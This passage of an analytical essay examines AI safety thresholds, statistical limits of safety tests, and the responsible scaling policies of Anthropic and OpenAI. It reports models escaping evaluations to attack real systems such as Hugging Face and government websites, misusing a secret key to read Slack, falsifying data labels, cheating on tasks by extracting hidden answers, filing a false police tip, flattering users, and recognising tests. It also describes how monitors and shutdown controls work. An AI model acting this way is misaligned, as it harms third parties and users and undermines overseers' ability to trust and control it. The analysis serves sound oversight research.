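METR responded by adding harder tasks, some that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons had doubled about every four months on the original tasks, and capabilities on tasks with checkable answers are still improving exponentially.

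Work that requires judgement is harder to score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models are getting better at this, and METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it. But these ratings depend on its staff's opinions, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

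Models may cross a threshold based on checkable tasks well before they can do a researcher's whole job. Developers could base the threshold on judgement instead, but then models may cross it before anyone can prove that they have.

Anthropic's present threshold avoids the problem by measuring the pace of progress, but that pace has been no easier to settle. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July may plausibly have crossed the threshold, although it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations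 leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when METR studied Anthropic's progress again in October, it estimated that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra read the same findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

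On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration.

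Counting expectations is sensible because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check a private forecast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

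### What a usable threshold needs

A threshold needs an observable proxy, a result clear enough that two teams running the same test would agree on it. Anthropic's 2023 task list met that standard and was still a poor threshold, because passing the tasks was weak evidence of danger. So the developer also needs to explain how the result is linked to harm, stating who would gain from the ability, what they can't do now and how much more damage they could cause. Critics can then challenge that explanation. If they show that novices with excellent written plans still fail in the laboratory, the developer should stop using written plans as a proxy.

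A threshold also needs a safety margin, even a rough one, because models improve between tests. Suppose a developer tests every six months and wants safeguards in place before a model can do tasks that take a person 40 hours. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every four months, it grows about 2.8-fold in six months, so the developer should act when a model can do tasks of about 14 hours. It should act earlier still if the estimate is uncertain or the safeguards take months to build. This calculation is rough and applies to software tasks.

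The developer should decide in advance when it will review its thresholds. Thresholds need revising, and several of Anthropic's changes were improvements. But Anthropic narrowed its threshold for AI research on 8 July 2026, a week before the date by which METR thinks the company's models may have crossed it. The reasons for the change may have been sound, but a developer will face less suspicion of changing thresholds to suit a model if it revises them on a fixed schedule and applies the old wording to any model already under test.

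Finally, the developer needs to write a rule for ambiguous results before anyone sees them. Suppose it had promised safeguards for any model that made novices at least 1.5 times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks. Active Site's estimate of 1.4 is below that threshold, but the interval extends to 2.62. The developer would add the safeguards if it had agreed to treat unclear results as crossing the threshold, but not if it had agreed to wait for proof of danger. Without a rule, the people who want to release the model can argue for whichever reading suits them.

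## Working out what a passed test shows

Passing a safety test is a reason to think a model is less likely to be dangerous only if the test stops dangerous models more often than safe ones. How much less likely depends on those two rates and on how likely the model seemed to be dangerous before the test. Nobody knows these numbers precisely for AI models, but rough guesses are enough to tell a useful test from a useless one.

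Here, a model passes a test if the result gives no reason to hold the model back. A model therefore passes a test of a dangerous skill by scoring low.

### The chance of danger after a pass

Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous before anyone tests it. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it stops, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of safe models it stops. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed:

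*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so *p* is 5 per cent, and that the test has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. It stops 45 of the 50 dangerous models and 190 of the 950 safe ones. Of the 765 models that pass, five (about 0.65 per cent) are dangerous.

Suppose the test stops only 20 per cent of the dangerous models, the same share as of the safe ones. Then 800 models pass, and 40 of them, again 5 per cent, are dangerous. The developers have held back 200 models and learned nothing about the rest. Whenever *s* equals *f*, the gate is pure procedure, however carefully people run it and even if it stops 90 per cent of all models. If *s* is lower than *f*, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous.

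Small differences in sensitivity can change the decision. Suppose, as before, that the right policy is to stop any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. At 90 per cent sensitivity, the remaining risk is 0.65 per cent, which is low enough to release the model. At 80 per cent, it is 1.3 per cent, which is too high. The decision changes at about 85 per cent sensitivity, and few developers could claim to know their tests' sensitivity that precisely.

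The risk that remains after a passed test also depends on the starting risk. If the model had an even chance of being dangerous, passing the first test would leave an 11 per cent chance that it was. A developer whose new model is far more capable than its previous one should therefore not reuse the old starting risk.

Adding tests helps only if they miss different things. If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, passing both lowers the risk from 5 per cent to about 0.08 per cent. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, the risk stays at 0.65 per cent, the same as after passing the first test alone.

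Developers have few known dangerous models on which to measure their tests' sensitivity. They can instead submit deliberately flawed cases to the gate and look for reasons the tests would miss a real danger.

### No failures in a thousand tests

Many tests count how often a model does something wrong, such as lying about its work. The best possible result is zero, but that does not mean the model never fails. If its true failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the upper limit on *q* at the usual 95 per cent confidence. For more than about 30 tests, the limit is close to

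3 ÷ *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

After 1,000 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests would fail about 300,000 times. To bring the upper limit down to one failure in a million, the developer would need three million tests with no failures.

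The upper limit is a pessimistic figure, and using it as a best estimate can cause mistakes. For example, a developer that uses the upper limit for a new model and the observed rate for an old one may keep the worse model. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating openly what one believed before the tests and keeping the whole range of uncertainty, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". The result depends on that starting belief. Two standard choices, both meant to assume very little, give averages of about 100,000 and 50,000 failures in the same example.

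O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains that the rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the chance of failure is constant. To apply the result to real use, one must also assume that the tests resemble real use.

An experiment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much that last assumption matters. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified data labels. When the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, its failure rate was at most 0.015 per cent. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent, about eleven times that limit. The limit was correct for the first prompt, but it doesn't apply to the different prompts that users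 write.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a larger difference when it gave Astra simulated hacking challenges. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Astra never attacked the decoys that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI cautions that this does not establish how the model would behave elsewhere. A broader test, using ordinary work, exposed faults that the decoys had not. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra generate the last turn of each again. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases, about one in 1,600. In one, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

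### When every model gets the same result

A test is saturated when new models all score near the top. This makes *s* equal *f*, because every model fails if the test measures a dangerous skill, and every model passes if it measures good behaviour.

OpenAI has dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions try to hijack a model, because recent models had saturated them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar problem with a test of how well a model can run influence campaigns. A version of the model without the usual safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic also stopped running its automated tests of AI research because recent models had beaten the best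 human scores on many of them.

In biology, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 0.22. Such scores cannot show that a model is safe, which is half of what Anthropic means by the zone of ambiguity. The company applies its safeguards anyway. For the higher threshold, on novel weapons, Anthropic relied heavily on expert opinion. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third rated it zero. Expert opinion doesn't saturate, but its sensitivity is unknown when experts disagree this widely.

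Harder tests can distinguish between models again, but they cost more. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) compares three tests of hacking ability. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the vulnerable lines of code. Real attackers don't get this hint, so success is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, but a model that fails even with the hint is probably not much of a threat. BountyBench has a wider range of tasks, which helps keep scores from bunching near zero or the maximum. CyberGym is more realistic still and appears to cost the most.

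An easy test with hints should have high sensitivity and many false alarms. A developer can therefore start with it and run the realistic tests only if the model succeeds.

### Weak effort and short deadlines

A model may have a skill that its testers never draw out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report AI capabilities, cites Apollo's observation that models often fail when tested without examples or tools but succeed with a better set-up. Anthropic's testers made this kind of mistake in 2024.

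Better elicitation can be cheap. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) opened two hacking contests to teams that built AI agents and offered a total of $7,500 in prizes. AI teams reached the top 5 per cent in a contest with 400 teams and the top 10 per cent in one with 8,000. Petrov and Volkov argue that some earlier evaluations "dramatically underestimated" what AI could do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have reportedly added scaffolding, software that helps a model plan and use tools, to some models and found greater hacking ability than pre-release tests had.

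If weak elicitation cut the sensitivity in the first example from 90 to 45 per cent, the risk after a pass would be about 3.5 per cent instead of 0.65 per cent. Money alone won't always prevent weak elicitation. Anthropic describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "challenging and error-prone" even for expert researchers who know these models well.

Testers may also not know how to score what they see. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. A developer with a 40-hour threshold could have used the same runs to conclude that the model was above it or below it.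 METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

Elicitation takes time, and testers often have little. In April 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Outside testers' access has varied since then. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which the blogger miclchen compiled with AI help and only spot-checked, lists four weeks between METR's first access to GPT-5 and the model's release in August 2025. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Under the European Union's code of practice for such models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Many developers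 do not publish how long testers had, so the list can't establish a trend.

A short deadline does the most damage when testers need to invent new tests. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time. Declining was more useful than a hurried pass, as long as whoever approved the release did not treat the absence of a finding as a sign of safety.

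### When a model recognises the test

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real conversations and coding sessions. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each company's family, the newest model did best. These results show what models can do when asked, and they may not use the ability unprompted.

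The evidence is mixed on whether models act on a suspicion that they are being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. But models may grow suspicious mainly when a task is blatantly dangerous, and they might have been more careful with those tasks anyway. One model reasoned that the "correct" response was perhaps to refuse, then did what the operator had asked.

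*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites more direct evidence from OpenAI and Apollo. A model misbehaved covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being tested. In June 2026, however, Anthropic reported that test awareness had risen sharply in Claude Sonnet 5, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse, if the model misbehaves because it thinks nothing in the test is real. Awareness can therefore raise the false-alarm rate as well as lower sensitivity, and both changes make a pass less informative.

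Some testers have begun to discount their own results. Apollo found signs that Astra was aware of being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and only three days of testing. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often recognised them, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The set consisted of many variants of three scenarios, so even if the model had not recognised them, it would have been closer to three tests than to hundreds.

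### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review. The company had begun rewarding the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

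Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model through its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had tested well, and it decided to launch.

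The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The formula helps to explain why the good numbers were such weak evidence. A sycophantic model can do maths and write code as well as any other, so tests of those abilities are as likely to stop it as to stop a balanced one, and *s* equals *f*. The trial with users, whose result reassured OpenAI, was probably worse than useless for detecting this fault, because people tend to like being agreed with. Suppose such a trial stops 20 per cent of balanced updates but only 5 per cent of sycophantic ones. If 5 per cent of updates are sycophantic before the trial, 5.9 per cent of those that pass will be.

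OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules. Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch. The company promised to act on rough measures or testers' impressions even when the trial with users looks good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process and planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give direct feedback. It said it would publish the known limitations of even small updates.

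Giving testers' doubts more weight is sensible, since theirs was the only check that picked up a sign of trouble. If, for example, testers objected to 60 per cent of bad updates and 15 per cent of good ones, their approval would lower the risk that an update is bad from 5 per cent to 2.4 per cent, but their objections would delay some good updates. These figures are hypothetical, as OpenAI has not published the real rates. It described the testers' misgivings about an update that went wrong, but did not say how often they had similar misgivings about updates that turned out fine. If they thought most new versions felt slightly off, their warning was weaker than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI could measure these rates by recording each tester's verdict before every launch and comparing it with what users later reported.

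## Deciding where the gate stands and what crossing it triggers

The consequences of a finding affect whether reviewers are willing to make it. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would stop a company's work for years, the company's staff have a strong reason to decide that it hasn't. They can be candid when the finding would change nothing, but then it protects nobody. A gate that stands only at release can also come too late, because a model can do damage during training and testing.

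### A consequence too severe to use

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is an insider's account of how a severe consequence can distort risk assessment. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite that became version 3.0 in February 2026.

Under the old policy, a model that crossed one of the higher thresholds for biological weapons or AI research would have needed much stronger protection. Anthropic had not specified the details, but people generally took this to mean protecting the model's weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so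 heavily that the effect was similar.

Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky expected little public benefit from it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky had been pushing for a year to change the policy, so he had a reason to stress its faults. But his admission is more believable because it also casts doubt on assessments that Anthropic had asked the public to trust. Outsiders cannot tell whether the pressure changed any of those assessments.

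The severity of the consequence can affect whether a developer finds that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose a developer would lose 100 units if its model were dangerous. Extra safeguards would prevent half of that loss, but would waste 2 units if the model were safe. A long pause would prevent all of it, but would waste 300. On average, the developer gains from adding safeguards if the chance of danger is above about 4 per cent (2 ÷ 52), but gains from pausing only if it is above 75 per cent (300 ÷ 400). If the chance is 40 per cent and the policy offers only carrying on or pausing, the developer is better off finding that the model has not crossed the threshold. The policy then prevents none of the harm from a dangerous model, although requiring safeguards would have prevented half of it.

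This is a good argument for adding a milder step, but less so for removing the severe one, because the pause would be justified at 90 per cent.

The old policy worked where its requirements were hard but possible to meet. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons without something like it. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and people cooperated because the goal was public and the leadership backed it. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products, while other staff had to handle complaints about false alarms, decide on customers' requests for exemptions, and get partner platforms to run the same checks.

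A critic who replied to the post doubted that this was much of a success. The critic estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model with about ten hours' effort, which would hardly delay a serious attempt to build a weapon. The estimate is rough, because the critic said they had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

Karnofsky thinks the policy had mixed effects on security. It increased the company's effort, but he worries that it drew attention to protecting the weights and away from many small, dull improvements. For the higher security levels, the urgency disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He concludes that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable.

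### What replaced the pause

Karnofsky thinks the old list of thresholds and safeguards was meant to do three jobs at once: recommend what the whole industry should do, give Anthropic a framework for assessing risk in public, and push the company to improve its own safeguards. Version 3.0 has a separate document or section for each.

Anthropic's recommendations to the industry still match capabilities with demanding safeguards, but the company no longer promises to meet them unilaterally. Its own plans are now in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers models used only inside the company as well as those on sale. The report has to explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together, and where Anthropic's protections fall short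 of what it recommends to everyone.

If Anthropic goes ahead with a model it considers high-risk, it must explain in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company also says it will not weaken its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Crossing a threshold therefore now leads mainly to disclosure, and the company decides at the time whether to pause.

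Anthropic also considered keeping the commitment but defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. This would have been worse than dropping the commitment, because outsiders would have seen a gate that appeared to work instead of knowing that it was gone.

Karnofsky predicted that honest assessments would be easier once they had lighter consequences. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI research, and meeting it did not oblige the company to pause. This is some evidence for the prediction, but Anthropic was writing for investors, and companies have legal reasons to disclose risks to them. The wording of the threshold had also changed, so it is hard to say how much the lighter consequence contributed to the declaration.

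### The critics and the replies

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model. The company promises to make a good argument for its decision, but it also decides what counts as a good argument.

Karnofsky accepts that the text doesn't force the company to write good Risk Reports or set good goals. He expects outsiders to compare what different companies publish, so that a thorough report from one puts pressure on the others. This could work for the quality of the reasoning, which readers can judge. It works less well for evidence they can't see, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment. External review may fill some of that gap.

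Missing a goal also has milder consequences under the new policy. A team that misses a Roadmap goal faces embarrassment, annoyed leaders and perhaps a worse performance review, but the company doesn't have to stop training models. Karnofsky replies that the old policy also worked mostly through these pressures, and that people work harder towards a goal they can reach. But by his account, many people at the company already care about reducing risk, and missing a safety goal may not embarrass anyone at a company where few do.

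Williams and Freund hope other developers will adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps, but fear that some will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without offering enough in return. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since loosened their commitments too, but they had their own commercial reasons, so this doesn't prove that they followed Anthropic. Karnofsky thinks little was lost, because he did not believe such a policy would make any leading developer slow down significantly.

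The angriest objection is about trust. The critic who replied to Karnofsky reports that Anthropic employees described the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to a mast, and that some also said Anthropic would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. The critic had predicted that the company would rewrite this security requirement before having to meet it, and says employees dismissed the prediction.

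Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment. METR's original proposal also suggested an escape clause, under which a cautious developer could continue if reckless rivals posed an unacceptable risk, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

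Anthropic could have kept the commitment until it needed this clause. Karnofsky leaned against waiting because he expected that the announcement would alarm nobody and that other developers would learn from it that they could scrap a promise once it became inconvenient. They may learn the same thing from Anthropic dropping the promise early. Under the clause, the company would also have had to say plainly that its models were dangerous in order to continue, and that statement would have been harder to overlook than a passage in a long Risk Report.

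Karnofsky does think a pause could be right in some circumstances, and has a private document describing them, but he has little confidence that he could define them well enough for a commitment. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected that a company that paused alone would look deluded and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. If a company published the circumstances as guidance, without promising to act on them, outsiders could at least ask why it was carrying on once they applied.

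### How the Roadmap goals have fared

By 19 October 2026, Anthropic had removed five of the original goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It counts four as complete and has retired the fifth. It keeps a dated log of changes and lists the goals' original wording under *Previous goals*, so readers can check how it graded itself.

Two of the completed goals were mainly about producing documents. The first was an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, which Anthropic finished on 29 March, three days early. It had promised to set a new goal within six weeks of the report or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not, because a large project on the subject was already under way. The second was a set of policy proposals, which Anthropic had promised by 1 July and logged as complete on 8 July.

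A third goal was to start ambitious research on security, which Anthropic had done by 2 April. It then set more specific targets, including one to list the components it would need to run its main work under extreme security and estimate the cost. In May it moved the deadline for this target from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could first work on ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. Karnofsky wanted this kind of flexibility, and Anthropic's reason is plausible, since he had worried about neglect of ordinary security. Anthropic says it "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal by September, though it gave little attention to physical security, which was meant to be part of it.

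The clearest success was in testing safeguards. Anthropic had promised an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It tested its automated system on eight questions against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests took weeks or months. Anthropic finished almost three months early. The company ran the comparison itself, but the system could have lost, so this result is more informative than a finished report.

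The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, but it stopped running this check routinely because the check had found nothing that existing reviews were missing. It had also planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly on deliberately misaligned models, and did so less extensively than it had intended.

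That may have sensibly removed a useless step, but a check can find nothing either because the data are clean or because it misses the conflicts in them. Anthropic could have found out which by planting some conflicting examples in the sample and counting how many the check caught. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date, saying it wanted to think about which goals help most with alignment. It has promised to keep the public constitution up to date in the meantime.

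Anthropic's later goals are harder. By 1 January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for sabotage and theft. By July it aims to have made a "strong majority" of the security improvements on a list. Outsiders will find it difficult to judge whether it has met the security goal if they cannot see the list.

### OpenAI acts on a doubt

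OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best example so far of an AI gate that changed a company's plans, although an accident had already given OpenAI reason to be careful. The episode partly disproved Karnofsky's claim, made less than six months earlier, that no leading developer would slow down significantly because of such a policy.

OpenAI took only a few days to decide that it could not rule out the Critical level. The evaluations behind the decision showed large advances in both programming and hacking. The company reached its conclusion on 6 August and announced it the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI paused any work that did not yet meet stricter standards for isolation, network access and protection of the weights.

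This response suited the evidence. OpenAI was still unsure, so it chose a measure it could impose immediately and lift one project at a time. Staff could resume a project by moving it to a more secure environment, and the company moved safety and alignment projects first. Eleven days later, many projects were still on hold.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) responded to both the doubt about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. The two-week pause after the break-in applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The largest such run planned was still on hold while OpenAI gathered evidence from smaller ones.

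The same announcement described new monitoring of models as they train and work. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

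The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is unusual for a decision that staff may have to make several times a week. The monitoring is also a large recurring cost for something that customers don't see. OpenAI estimates that it requires extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of what is used to run the monitored models, not of the company's total.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. By then it had better evidence than three weeks earlier. While working through the fresh set of browser-engine flaws, Astra had found and used two that nobody had known about. Experts had also tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. These trials measured the threshold capability much more directly than a benchmark score, because the threshold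 is about real systems.

A model can reach the Critical level either by succeeding against "many" well-protected systems or by carrying out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI described Astra in terms of the first condition, although the published evidence covers only a few systems and the second condition does not require many. It seems to have read the first condition cautiously, perhaps because the safeguards were nearly ready by then. Astra went on sale two days later.

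OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access later to people who defend computer systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security. For customers using the API, the task would stop. OpenAI accepted some disruption to customers in order to limit a known danger.

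The process took 27 days from the first announcement to the release. A gate that delays a release by weeks is far easier to use than one that might stop a company for years, which supports Karnofsky's point about achievable targets. This case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had needed a year.

Another weakness is that OpenAI set some of the conditions for resuming while the work was on hold. It says it established "higher bars" for the safety and security of training, then restarted the large run once those were in place. Outsiders had no earlier version of the conditions to compare these with, so they can't tell whether the work met a fixed standard or the company settled for what it could build by late August. A developer can avoid this doubt by writing down the conditions for ending a pause before it needs to pause.

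### Where OpenAI's rewrite stands

OpenAI wrote in August that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. Axios reported that the company was already rewriting the document because models were reaching levels that had been hypothetical when most of it was written.

The new rules have since come out in parts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and adds that a framework to codify this is in preparation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

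*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI now trains models in environments without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Once someone gives the order to stop, research systems must cut off a model's output within 35 seconds. In August, staff had half an hour to decide whether an alarm was false, so the human decision may now be the slowest part of the process.

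No complete replacement for the April 2025 framework seems to have appeared by early December. The pieces of a replacement are stricter about training than the old framework was, but readers have to assemble them, and it is unclear which would take precedence if they conflicted.

It is also unclear who will apply them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI broke up the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A gate depends on people with the time and authority to run it, so a new text would not settle the question.

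### Harm before release

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. According to Fortune (2026), the break-in involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. No customer was using them, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident, but the company hadn't applied them to its own evaluation. It also wasn't running its monitoring on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company having underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

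The Preparedness Framework left the same gap. It requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had rated Sol as High. But the company has to test a model's hacking abilities to find out whether it is Critical, and the break-in happened during such a test. Developers therefore have to contain a model before they measure it, in case it is more capable than they think.

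In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On 9 October, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

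Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police treated the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models and had been on sale since the previous year. It had already passed whatever review its release required, and a stricter threshold for new, more powerful models would not have prevented the incident.

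Anthropic considered the impact minimal, and nothing in its account suggests otherwise. The delay is more worrying, because a company that takes two months to notice a harmless action might take as long to notice a harmful one. In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the immediate danger, but models can often reach the internet in real use, so tests without it may be less informative about how they behave in those conditions. Simulated websites could restore some realism, though a capable model may recognise them as fake.

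### Training, internal use or release

A developer can put a gate before a training run, before its own staff start using a model, or before release. Reviewers have the most evidence at a gate before release, because the model is finished and testers can measure what it does. Outsiders can also observe this gate most easily. But by then the model may have spent months running code in the company's systems, where it could break out or someone could steal it.

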